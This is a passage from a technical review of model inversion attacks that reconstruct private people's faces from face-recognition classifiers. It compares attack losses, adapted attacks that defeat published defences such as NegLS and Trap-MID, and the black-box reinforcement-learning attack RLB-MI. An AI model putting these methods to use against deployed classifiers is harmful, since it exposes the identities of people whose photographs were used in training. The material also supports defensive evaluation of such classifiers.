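$$L_{P} = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert_2^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ has 0.9999 in the chosen person's place and 0 elsewhere. The formula measures distance inside a ball where lengths grow without limit towards the edge. Using 0.9999 instead of 1 keeps $v$ just inside the ball, since a point on the edge would be infinitely far away.

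For logits (2, 1, 0) the loss is 9.21, for (10, 1, 0) it is 7.60, and for (15, 1, 0) it is 7.20. In this example the loss falls roughly with the logarithm of the target logit, so the slope is about −0.5 at a target logit of 2 and −0.1 at 10. The gradient does not vanish because $u$ depends on the target logit's share of the total, which keeps growing after the probability has reached 0.9998. With hundreds of classes the total is larger and the slope smaller, but the slope still does not vanish as the probability approaches 1.

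The Poincaré loss also differs between the two images from the previous section that have the same cross-entropy. It is 7.60 for logits (10, 1, 0) and 10.58 for (2, −7, −8). However, it is the same for images whose logits differ only by a positive factor, because scaling the logits doesn't change $u$.

Struppek and colleagues removed or changed one part of PPA at a time in attacks on a ResNeSt-101 classifier trained on FaceScrub. The full attack scored 94.0%. The score fell to 76.0% with cross-entropy in place of the Poincaré loss, 79.4% with an added discriminator, and 80.5% without the final selection. Removing the starting selection or the random crops during the search lowered it much less, to 90.3% and 92.5% respectively.

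PPA also beat its predecessors on a ResNet-18, with 88.5% against 61.6% for VMI, 13.1% for GMI and 5.7% for KED-MI. VMI used the same generator as PPA, but some of PPA's lead may come from its final selection, which discards three quarters of the images before scoring. PPA took about five minutes per person, while VMI took at least 35.

### The max-margin loss and a common test

PLG-MI, the attack in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, trains its generator on labels from the target model and searches with the max-margin loss:

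$$L_{MM} = -o_k + \max_{j \neq k} o_j$$

The max-margin loss has a slope of −1 for the target logit and +1 for the largest other logit, however confident the classifier is. Unlike the logit loss, it depends only on the difference between these logits, so with the target logit listed first, it gives −9 for both (10, 1, 0) and (2, −7, −8). The loss comes from research on adversarial examples, where it helps to fool classifiers. This makes it a slightly worrying choice for an inversion attack, which is meant to avoid adversarial examples. To reduce the risk of producing them, PLG-MI, like PPA, evaluates randomly altered copies of each image.

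Qiu and colleagues also ran the Poincaré and max-margin losses in the PPA test described in the previous section. The table gives the attack accuracy, in per cent, for these two losses, cross-entropy and the logit loss.

| Loss | Target model only | With three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.9 | 94.6 |
| Poincaré | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Max-margin | 81.2 | 91.8 |
| Logit | 88.6 | 94.5 |

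Without surrogates, the Poincaré loss performs best, although its lead over the logit loss is only slightly larger than the reported spread of about two points. It is the only loss that the surrogates did not help. Qiu and colleagues recommend the logit loss when surrogates are available, but it only matches cross-entropy in accuracy. Its images are closer than cross-entropy's to the private photographs when distance is measured with features from FaceNet, a separate face recogniser, but further away when measured with features from the evaluation classifier.

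The comparison may favour the Poincaré loss, because PPA's standard learning rate was chosen for that loss. A loss with a different slope might need a different rate.

### Negative smoothing and larger steps

That possibility is the starting point for the adapted attacks of Smith and colleagues. The attacks combine the tenfold learning rate, 0.05 instead of 0.005, with either plain cross-entropy or its negatively smoothed version:

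$$L_\alpha = -\sum_{j} q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_k = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_{j \neq k} = \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha = -0.05$. Ordinary label smoothing uses a positive $\alpha$, so that the classifier aims for a little less than certainty. With a negative $\alpha$ the target for the chosen person is above 1, which no probability can reach.

The slope with respect to the target logit is $p_k - q_k$. FaceScrub has 530 people, so $q_k$ is 1.0499, and as $p_k$ approaches 1 the slope tends to −0.0499 instead of 0. In the same limit, the slope for each of the other logits is about +0.0001, so the search keeps lowering those logits too, and the loss has no minimum.

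The table compares the slopes for the target logit in the three-class examples. With only three classes, the limit for negative smoothing is −0.033.

| Loss | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (10, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.335 | −0.00017 |
| Poincaré | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Max-margin, or logit without its penalty | −1 | −1 |
| Negative smoothing, $\alpha = -0.05$ | −0.37 | −0.034 |

Smith and colleagues ran both adapted attacks on classifiers with nine defences and on others with standard training techniques. The results below, in per cent, are for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. The first column of figures is the classifier's accuracy on test photographs, and the other three are attack accuracy.

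| Training | What it does | Test | Standard PPA | Cross-entropy, 10× rate | Negative smoothing, 10× rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Ordinary training | 94.3 | 82.3 | 86.1 | 96.9 |
| MID | Limits what the output reveals about the input | 95.0 | 39.1 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| BiDO | Weakens the dependence of internal features on the input | 92.0 | 75.4 | 57.5 | 87.6 |
| TL-DMI | Keeps early layers from public training and tunes only later ones | 89.1 | 15.1 | 36.7 | 45.9 |
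| NegLS | Trains with negative label smoothing, which makes the classifier overconfident | 91.1 | 10.5 | 46.7 | 69.2 |
| Trap-MID | Plants a trigger pattern for each class to lure the search away from real features | 92.6 | 40.1 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| RoLSS | Removes the last stage's skip connection, a shortcut that carries gradients | 88.6 | 47.4 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| RoLSS-SSF | Weakens that connection instead of removing it | 86.9 | 34.3 | 44.2 | 49.2 |
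| MIDRE | Blanks out random patches of the photographs | 94.1 | 45.6 | 42.1 | 70.4 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of photographs and their labels | 97.1 | 48.8 | 90.6 | 87.1 |
| Adversarial training, mild | Trains on slightly altered photographs meant to fool the classifier | 92.8 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 |
| Adversarial training, strong | Does the same with larger alterations | 89.1 | 43.0 | 54.5 | 63.2 |
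| AT-AT | Makes the classifier easy to fool with tiny alterations | 94.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Trap-MID leaks more under the adapted attack than the undefended classifier does under standard PPA. NegLS loses most of its apparent protection. Its gradients under standard PPA already traced the eyes, nose and mouth, even though that attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time, so they contained information that the search failed to use. Only AT-AT keeps its protection, but it is a research tool for studying the link between privacy and adversarial robustness, and its classifier is too easy to fool to deploy.

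The pattern changed little with the classifier's architecture. Against a DenseNet-169 trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose from 89.0% to 97.8% with no defence and from 20.8% to 83.9% with NegLS. The dataset mattered more. Against a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA with NegLS, attack accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

### No loss wins everywhere

Negative smoothing with the higher learning rate was the best attack on 10 of the 13 classifiers in the table. Cross-entropy was the best attack against MID and Mixup but did worse than standard PPA against BiDO and MIDRE. The experiment changed the loss and the learning rate together and did not include the Poincaré loss at the higher rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the loss.

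Switching to cross-entropy and raising the learning rate probably work together. Struppek's team, which also invented NegLS, had tested the defence against each change separately and missed the weakness that Smith and colleagues found by combining them. PPA's optimiser, Adam, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which may be why plain cross-entropy remains usable despite its tiny gradient. A larger learning rate helps the search leave a poor starting face.

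The ranking changes again with IF-GMI, which also searches StyleGAN2 but adjusts the generator's intermediate features as well as its latent vector. It uses the Poincaré loss by default. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, this default was best for 10 of the same 13 classifiers. Against the undefended classifier it reached 97.6% attack accuracy, compared with 90.8% for negative smoothing and 78.1% for cross-entropy, both at ten times the learning rate. The one large exception was the NegLS classifier, where negative smoothing raised accuracy from 8.7% to 53.2%. Smith and colleagues suggest that trying several learning rates, instead of one fixed tenfold increase, might improve the adapted IF-GMI attacks.

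Claims that one loss is best therefore hold only for a particular attack, learning rate and target model. The evidence supports a narrower claim that plain cross-entropy is a weak choice at PPA's standard learning rate without surrogates. Several changes bring it close to the alternatives. A defender should test against all of them and take the worst result, as Smith and colleagues did. A real attacker would find it harder to choose among them without an evaluation classifier.

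### Premature saturation

Some defences make the gradient problem worse by raising the classifier's confidence on people outside its training set. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the probability that face classifiers gave to their top guess on photographs of such people. The average was 0.42 for an undefended ResNet-152, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for NegLS.

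A generative attack starts from faces of strangers, because the generator was not trained on images of the victim. In an undefended classifier, high confidence in the victim's identity covers only a small region of latent space around the victim's likeness, so rising confidence leads the search towards it. In the three defended classifiers, high confidence spreads over large regions far from that likeness. The search enters one of these regions early, the probability approaches 1, the gradient shrinks, and the face stops changing while it still looks like someone else. Zhang, Lan and colleagues call this premature saturation.

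They trained eight versions of each defence with similar test accuracy and compared confidence on strangers with attack accuracy. The correlations were −0.96 for BiDO, −0.94 for MIDRE and −0.91 for NegLS. A stronger setting of a defence may change many things at once, and any of these could explain the correlation, so they also altered the confidence directly.

They used temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them, but neither changes the order of the classes or the test accuracy. At $T = 0.25$, for example, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (8, 4, 0), and confidence rises from 67% to 98%.

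Raising $T$ from 4 to 35 on a defended classifier lowered its confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% (24% in the paper's introduction) to 84%. Sharpening the undefended classifier raised its confidence on strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

The experiment shows that overconfidence hurts the attack, but it is weaker evidence that a vanishing gradient is the reason. The Poincaré loss ignores any common scaling of the logits, so dividing them by 35 leaves the loss and its gradient direction in latent space unchanged. Zhang, Lan and colleagues used PPA with its default Poincaré loss, so the temperature should have acted through the two selection stages, which rank images by probability. When nearly every candidate scores 1.0, that ranking is useless, and softening the probabilities makes it informative again.

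The result counts against the defences in either case, because an attacker with white-box access can also divide the logits by 35.

Overconfidence does not fully explain why attacks do worse against some classifiers. The softened classifier was slightly less confident on strangers than the undefended one, yet the attack scored six points lower against it. PPA reached only 25.9% against TL-DMI, whose confidence on strangers was just 0.48. The clearest counterexample is BiDO+, a version of BiDO that also trains on photographs of strangers. It cut BiDO's confidence on strangers from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.4%.

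These defences also have a practical drawback. A system that checks faces against a watchlist must reject people who are not on it, usually by requiring a minimum confidence. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to strangers will match many of them to someone on the list.

### Two results on Mixup

Zhang, Lan and colleagues recommend Mixup as a defence without this drawback. Mixup replaces each training photograph with a blend of two, weighted $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and blends their labels in the same way. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, it cut PPA's attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9%, while test accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6% and confidence on strangers dropped to 0.27. Soft labels alone did not explain the effect, since ordinary label smoothing left attack accuracy at 86.3%. Mixup gave the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight cases across two datasets, two architectures and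 two attacks.

Smith and colleagues found that Mixup gave much less protection. Their adapted attack raised accuracy against it from 48.8% to 90.6% on FaceScrub and from 25.6% to 66.8% on CelebA, both with ResNet-152.

The two setups differ too much for a direct comparison. Both papers draw $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution whose single parameter sets the strength of the blending, but Smith and colleagues set it to 0.4 and Zhang, Lan and colleagues to 2.5. Both photographs contribute at least a quarter of the blend about 75% of the time at 2.5, but only about 29% of the time at 0.4, where most training images are close to an ordinary photograph of one person. The undefended ResNet-152 classifiers also differed in test accuracy on CelebA, with 91.8% in *Confidently Wrong* and 84.5% in the tests by Smith and colleagues.

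The attacks also differ. Zhang, Lan and colleagues used only PPA and a variant that fine-tunes the generator, both with the default Poincaré loss, and neither paper ran an adapted attack on strongly blended training data. Strong Mixup may well protect better than weak Mixup, since standard PPA scored 10.9% against the strong kind and 48.8% against the weak. But Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that the search against Mixup has small gradients and stops far from the victim, and the adapted attack corrected this kind of poor optimisation elsewhere. The 10.9% is therefore best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

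### What the generator filters out

All these losses act on the image through the same few quantities. The gradient of any of them with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \nabla_x o_i$$

The loss determines only the weights in a weighted sum of logit gradients, which come from the target model. Changing the loss can keep the overall gradient from vanishing or shift weight between the target class and competing classes, but it doesn't change the logit gradients. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, plotted the pixel gradients during PPA and found them very noisy with both cross-entropy and the Poincaré loss.

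The generator removes much of this noise. Let $J$ be the matrix whose columns show how the image changes when each latent number changes slightly. Backpropagation turns the pixel gradient into a latent gradient by multiplying it by $J^\top$. After a small step of size $\eta$, the image changes by approximately

$$G(z - \eta \nabla_z L) - G(z) \approx -\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x L$$

The result is always a combination of the columns of $J$. If the latent vector has 100 numbers and the image 12,288, the image can move in at most 100 independent directions, and any part of the pixel gradient perpendicular to all of them disappears. Moving in these directions turns one plausible face into another, for example by changing the jaw or hair. The set of images a generator can produce is called its manifold, and these directions are tangent to it. A search over raw pixels keeps the whole gradient, including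 the noise, and produces a meaningless pattern.

Peng and colleagues measure how much of the gradient lies along the manifold by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto the tangent directions. A cosine of 1 means the generator can follow the gradient completely. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $k$ latent numbers and $d$ pixel values, or 0.09 in the example above. Gradients from ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher. Smith and colleagues measured 0.144 for their undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, so only about 2% of the gradient's squared length lay along the manifold.

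Peng and colleagues hypothesised that classifiers leak more when their gradients align better with the manifold. To test this, they fine-tuned a classifier for 100 people with an extra term that rewards alignment on the training photographs, and attacked several versions with GMI and the logit loss.

| Alignment in training | Test accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary training) | 96.5 | 77.9 |
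| 0.253 | 94.9 | 79.7 |
| 0.339 | 93.8 | 80.8 |
| 0.406 | 91.8 | 69.7 |

Attack accuracy rose by three points even though the classifier became less accurate, which would normally make the attack harder. It then fell sharply, probably because the last classifier had lost too much of the information that distinguishes one person from another. The effect is in the predicted direction but small.

The idea was more useful for improving the attack. At each step, Peng and colleagues averaged the pixel gradient over 50 altered copies of the image, which partly cancelled the noise in the gradient. Copies with random crops, flips and small rotations worked better than copies with added random noise. On FaceScrub, they raised PPA's accuracy from 81.5% to 93.8% against a ResNet-18 and from 71.4% to 84.1% against a ResNeSt-50. The attack took 1.6 times as long against the ResNet-18 and 3.1 times as long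 against the ResNeSt-50.

Alignment is a poor guide to which classifiers are safe, however. Smith and colleagues measured it under standard PPA for 48 classifiers and found that it explained little of the variation in attack accuracy, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.085 on held-out classifiers. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, NegLS had better alignment than the undefended classifier (0.216 against 0.144), yet standard PPA mostly failed against it. Trap-MID had the worst alignment, at 0.011, but the adapted attack still reached 87.3% accuracy. The score describes only the gradients along one search's path, and a search with another loss or step size takes a different path.

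## Searching the generator's inputs with a reinforcement-learning agent

The attacks in the last two sections all backpropagate a loss through the target model, which a black-box attacker cannot do. Such an attacker can generate a face from any latent vector, submit it to the target model and compute a loss from the returned confidence vector. This loss scores that one latent vector but gives no direction in which to move it.

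The attacker could estimate the slope by changing each latent number slightly and querying again. With 100 latent numbers, each step takes 101 queries, so GMI's 1,500 steps would need about 150,000 queries from each starting point. Han and colleagues' attack, RLB-MI, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that proposes latent vectors likely to score well.

### Reinforcement learning

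In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, which may change the state, and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, a run of steps from start to end. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward comes when the game ends. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

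The generator and the target model together form the agent's environment, and the attacker computes the reward from the target model's confidence vector. The method suits a black-box attacker because the agent needs neither a formula for the environment nor its derivatives.

The drawback is that the agent can need a very large number of trials. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, warn that even fairly simple tasks can take millions of steps. The agent also has to divide its trials between actions that have already worked well and actions it has never tried, and too much of either wastes queries.

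### States, actions and the diversity factor

In RLB-MI the state is a latent vector. Each episode starts from a random one, $s_0$, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The action $a_t$ is a second latent vector of the same length, and the next state is a weighted mix of the two:

$$s_{t+1} = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t$$

Han and colleagues call $\alpha$ the diversity factor. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the new state lies halfway between the old state and the action. At $\alpha = 0.97$ it keeps 97% of the old state, so the final face depends heavily on the random start. At $\alpha = 0$ the new state is the action.

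The agent's action is a whole latent vector, so it can reach any point in the latent space in one move. Han and colleagues rejected the more obvious design, in which each action is a small displacement, because a latent space is unbounded and has many dimensions. The starting points vary widely and small displacements explore little of the space, so by their account the agent gets stuck in a poor spot or fails completely. They give no figures for this comparison.

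### The reward

After each move the attacker generates an image from the new state and another from the action, and submits both to the target model. Let $T_y(x)$ be the probability that the target model assigns to the chosen person $y$ on image $x$. The reward has three terms:

$$r_1 = \log T_y(G(s_{t+1})), \qquad r_2 = \log T_y(G(a_t))$$

$$r_3 = \log \max(p - q,\ \epsilon)$$

$$R_t = 2\,r_1 + 2\,r_2 + 8\,r_3$$

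The first two terms are cross-entropy losses with the sign reversed, one for the state and one for the action. The third uses the logarithm of $p - q$, where $p$ is the chosen person's probability in the image from the new state and $q$ is the highest probability of any other person in that image. A logarithm needs a positive number, so $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ replaces $p - q$ when the difference is zero or negative. All three terms are at most 0, and the highest possible reward is 0.

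Suppose that $\alpha = 0$, so that the state and the action give the same image, and that the target model assigns 0.6 to the chosen person and 0.3 to the best rival. Then $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both $\log 0.6 = -0.51$, $r_3$ is $\log(0.6 - 0.3) = -1.20$, and the reward is about −11.7. If the person instead gets 0.3 and the rival 0.5, the first two terms fall only to −1.20 each, but the third drops to its floor, $\log 10^{-7} = -16.1$. With its weight of 8, the third term contributes −129, and the reward is about −134.

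The table extends the calculation to other cases.

| Chosen person | Best rival | $2r_1 + 2r_2$ | $8r_3$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | −36.8 | −128.9 | −165.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | −18.4 | −128.9 | −147.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | −4.8 | −128.9 | −133.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | −3.7 | −128.9 | −132.6 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | −3.6 | −36.8 | −40.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | −2.0 | −9.6 | −11.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
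| 0.99 | 0.005 | −0.04 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The reward jumps when the chosen person's probability overtakes the best rival's. Raising the person's probability from 0.0001 to 0.40 while a rival still leads adds only 33 points to the reward. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 while the rival's falls from 0.41 to 0.40 adds 92 points, though the image hardly changes. The reward then levels off, and going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 1.5 points.

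The reward therefore depends mostly on whether the classifier identifies the right person. The first two terms make the reward vary slightly among images that the classifier assigns to someone else, so the agent still learns something from them.

On the winning side, the reward has the same weakness as cross-entropy and goes flat once the classifier is confident. A black-box attacker could avoid both this and the cliff by using the max-margin loss from the previous section. The confidence vector determines the differences between logits, so the attacker can compute the loss exactly, as $\log \max_{i \neq y} T_i - \log T_y$. With the sign reversed, the reward is 0.69 when the target class has probability 0.6 and its closest rival 0.3, −0.51 when they have 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 for a tie, and it keeps rising as the classifier becomes more certain. RLB-MI instead takes the logarithm of the difference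 between the two probabilities, and Han and colleagues did not try the max-margin version. That version would be less useful against a service that rounds its probabilities, because a rival's score would soon round to 0.

### Soft actor-critic

RLB-MI trains its agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues. The actor is a policy network that receives a state and returns a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws its action. The critic is a network that receives a state and an action and predicts the reward that will follow. SAC stores every trial in a replay buffer. At each update, it draws a random batch from the buffer, trains the critic to predict the recorded rewards, and then shifts the actor towards actions for which the critic predicts high rewards. This shift uses the critic's gradient, which the attacker can compute because the critic is the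 attacker's own network. SAC also adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the actor's choices, to keep the actor exploring. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because an actor trained against a single critic tends to find actions for which that critic overestimates the reward.

In RLB-MI, Han and colleagues used small actor and critic networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. The replay buffer holds up to a million trials, more than the attack ever makes, and each update samples 256 of them. With one update per trial, the attack reuses each query about 256 times on average.

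### What the cliff does to learning

At the start of the search, the target model classifies nearly every image as someone other than the target person, so nearly every reward lies between about −130 and −170. An image classified as the target, even narrowly, receives a far higher reward, and the replay buffer keeps it for later updates. Because the critic is a smooth function, it will tend to turn this sudden jump in reward into a gradual rise that begins some way into the failing region. The actor can then follow that rise towards the few successes.

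The critic learns by squared error, so an error of 100 at the boundary where the reward jumps counts thousands of times more than an error of 1.5 between confidences of 0.90 and 0.99. A small network trained this way will locate the boundary first and rank the images beyond it poorly.

The cliff may also interfere with exploration. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC is especially sensitive to the scale of the reward, because the reward is weighed against the entropy bonus. With small rewards, the policy in their tests stayed almost random. With large ones, it learned quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and got stuck on poor solutions. If the weight on the entropy bonus is fixed, a jump of 92 points could easily outweigh the bonus, and the agent would commit to the first region where the victim wins. Later versions of SAC adjust that weight during training, which would reduce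 the problem. Han and colleagues list the attack's other settings but give no entropy weight.

In practice, adding the third term raised Han and colleagues' attack accuracy from 57.6% to 79.3% against a Face.evoLVe classifier trained on CelebA, and lowered the KNN distance from 1,362 to 1,226. But removing the term also removes two thirds of the total reward weight, and SAC is sensitive to reward scale. Part of the 21.7-point gain could therefore come from a better reward scale. A run with larger weights on the first two terms would have tested this.

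### One step per episode

Han and colleagues describe the attack as path-finding, in which the agent guides a random latent vector step by step towards the victim's face. Their overview diagram shows a face changing between the initial and final states of an episode, but their main experiments use one step per episode and a diversity factor of 0.

With these settings, each episode has only one step, so no action affects a later decision. The agent receives a random vector and outputs another, which becomes the final state. The attacker scores the image generated from this second vector alone. The first two terms of the reward are identical, so the reward reduces to $4 \log T_y + 8 r_3$.

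The learning algorithm shrinks accordingly. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a tutorial page, gives the value that the critic learns to predict as

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,\big(\min_j Q_j(s', a') - \beta \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards, $Q_j$ the slowly updated copies of the two critics, $\pi$ the policy, $s'$ and $a'$ the next state and action, and $\beta$ the weight on entropy. The flag $d$ is 1 when the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. In a one-step episode $d$ is always 1, so every term after $r$ is zero and the critic predicts the immediate reward. The discount of 0.99 that Han and colleagues report therefore has no effect.

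A contextual bandit is a task in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and gets its reward immediately. RLB-MI's main setting is simpler because the best choice doesn't depend on the situation. The attacker searches for a single latent vector that maximises a fixed function, which is ordinary black-box optimisation.

Viquerat, Duvigneau and colleagues (2021) use reinforcement learning in this way deliberately. In *Policy-based optimization*, they argue that one-step episodes are enough when the policy to be learnt is independent of the state. They note that such an agent closely resembles an evolution strategy, which draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution, scores them, and moves the distribution towards the best. Their agent gets the same input every time, whereas RLB-MI's gets a new random vector in each episode and has to learn to ignore it, which probably wastes some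 of its trials.

The remaining parts of the reinforcement learning are still useful because the critic learns to approximate the reward for one person as a function of the latent vector, and the actor learns to increase that estimate. This gives a black-box attacker, who lacks the target model's gradient, an approximate gradient learned from scored examples. SAC keeps learning from all the candidates it has scored, whereas an evolution strategy doesn't learn a model of the reward and relies mainly on its recent candidates.

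With one-step episodes, the comparisons with other search methods test different optimisers on the same function. They are not evidence that planning a route through latent space helps. Han and colleagues do not compare one-step episodes with longer ones at the same number of queries.

### Which agent works best

Han and colleagues replaced SAC with two related algorithms, DDPG and TD3, in attacks on the Face.evoLVe classifier for CelebA. DDPG, the oldest of the three, has one critic and an actor that returns a single action with no built-in randomness. TD3 adds a second critic, uses the lower of the two critics' predictions, and includes other stabilising changes.

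| Agent | Attack accuracy (%) | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 38.0 | 1,532 |
| TD3 | 67.7 | 1,326 |
| SAC | 79.3 | 1,226 |

Han and colleagues attribute SAC's lead to its robustness in noisy environments, since each episode uses a new random vector and the confidence score is very sensitive to it. This explanation doesn't fit well with $\alpha = 0$, where the random vector never reaches the generator. The gain from DDPG to TD3 suggests a different one. An actor trained to maximize a single critic's score will find vectors that the critic scores too highly, just as a search over pixels finds patterns that a classifier scores too highly. A second critic corrects many of these errors. SAC also has a second critic, so its further 11.6-point gain more likely comes from its random policy and entropy bonus.

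None of these scores comes with a measure of spread across repeated runs. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the performance of a deterministic version of SAC varied widely between random seeds on a difficult robot-control task. DDPG is also deterministic, so its 38% in particular could be quite different in a second run.

### Results against other attacks

Han and colleagues compared their attack with MIRROR, the main black-box alternative, which searches latent space with a genetic algorithm. They also compared it with BREP-MI, which needs only the predicted label, and with KED-MI, a white-box attack. All the attacks except KED-MI used the same generator, so the comparison with MIRROR and BREP-MI isolates the effect of the search method. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent.

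| Private data | Target model | Public data | KED-MI | MIRROR | BREP-MI | RLB-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | VGG16 | CelebA | 70.3 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 65.9 |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | CelebA | 76.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| CelebA | Face.evoLVe | CelebA | 74.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| PubFig83 | Face.evoLVe | PubFig83 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| FaceScrub | Face.evoLVe | FaceScrub | 40.0 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 47.5 |
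| PubFig83 | Face.evoLVe | FFHQ | 30.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| FaceScrub | Face.evoLVe | FFHQ | 28.5 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| CelebA | Face.evoLVe | FFHQ | 42.7 | 26.6 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

RLB-MI had a higher success rate than MIRROR in every comparison, by 13 to 26 percentage points. A supervised inversion network, the only other black-box method in the test, never exceeded 11.1%. RLB-MI's lead over BREP-MI was smaller and less consistent. On PubFig83, which has 50 people, RLB-MI succeeded for 21 (42%) and BREP-MI for 20 (40%), and BREP-MI's images were slightly closer to the private photographs by both distance measures.

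The shared generator may have hurt MIRROR's results, because MIRROR was designed around StyleGAN, which produces much better faces.

RLB-MI's wins over KED-MI in seven of eight rows are more surprising, since KED-MI uses gradients that RLB-MI cannot. However, the margins on CelebA are small compared with the differences between laboratories' results. Nguyen and colleagues' higher scores for KED-MI against ResNet-152 and Face.evoLVe would put it level with RLB-MI or slightly ahead. An attacker with white-box access can also run RLB-MI, so a black-box win shows only that KED-MI fell short of the accuracy that white-box access allows. LOMMA later achieved much of the missing accuracy.

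With FFHQ as public data, RLB-MI's accuracy on CelebA fell from 79.3% to 43.3%. KED-MI and BREP-MI also lost more than 30 points each. RLB-MI lost 9 points on FaceScrub and only 2 on PubFig83. Han and colleagues suggest that the drops came from differences in cropping, lighting, background, age and gender. The original generators for PubFig83 and FaceScrub were also trained on images of few people, 33 and 330 respectively, so switching to FFHQ's 30,000 varied faces may have reduced accuracy less on those datasets.

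On handwritten digits, RLB-MI scored 100%, KED-MI 98%, BREP-MI 96% and GMI 84%. The generator was trained on handwritten letters. The test covered 10 images of each digit, and the top three scores are too close to 100% for the test to rank those attacks.

### Re-runs by other groups

Han and colleagues published their code and model weights in the repository *rlb mi*, and other groups have rerun the attack as a baseline for their own. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained new Face.evoLVe classifiers on the three face datasets and attacked them using FFHQ as public data. All figures are attack accuracy in per cent.

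| Private data | RLB-MI (Han) | KED-MI (Han) | RLB-MI (Liu) | KED-MI (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig83 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 62 | 63 |
| FaceScrub | 38.5 | 28.5 | 49 | 43 |
| CelebA | 43.3 | 42.7 | 33 | 34 |

In tests by Liu and colleagues, RLB-MI's score changed by 22 points on PubFig83 and 10 on CelebA, in opposite directions, and it kept its lead over KED-MI only on FaceScrub. They also attacked the CelebA classifiers used in earlier papers. RLB-MI scored 29% against VGG16, 39% against ResNet-152 and 41% against Face.evoLVe, and KED-MI scored 1 to 8 points higher on each. The finding that RLB-MI matches a white-box attack of 2020 still holds reasonably well, but these results don't support the claim that it beats one.

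In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test by attacking ready-made face recognisers from the internet. These classifiers distinguish thousands of people instead of 50 to 1,000 and take larger images. Li and colleagues ran each attack twice, once with a generator trained on CelebA and once with one trained on FFHQ.

| Private data | People | Target models | RLB-MI accuracy (%) |
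|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 2,622 | VGG16, VGG16 with batch normalisation | 61 to 71 |
| VGGFace2 | 8,631 | ResNet-50, InceptionV1 | 41 to 71 |
| CASIA | 10,575 | InceptionV1, SphereFace | 0 to 53 |

The SphereFace model had the lowest scores, 0% with one generator and 16% with the other. Li and colleagues regard even the better scores as inflated, because the evaluation classifier assigns some reconstructions that look badly distorted to the right person with high confidence. They attribute this to the large number of queries, which lets the search find adversarial examples that also fool a second network. They saw it most often on VGGFace, which has the fewest classes.

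RLB-MI does little to prevent this. Its reward contains no prior loss, and its formulas don't limit how far the action can be from the Gaussian region where the generator learned to make faces. The standard SAC actor squashes each entry of its action into a fixed range, which would keep the vectors from growing very large, but a vector can be unusual without any large entry. Li and colleagues found that clipping the latent vectors in their own attack to a range typical of the generator largely avoided the problem.

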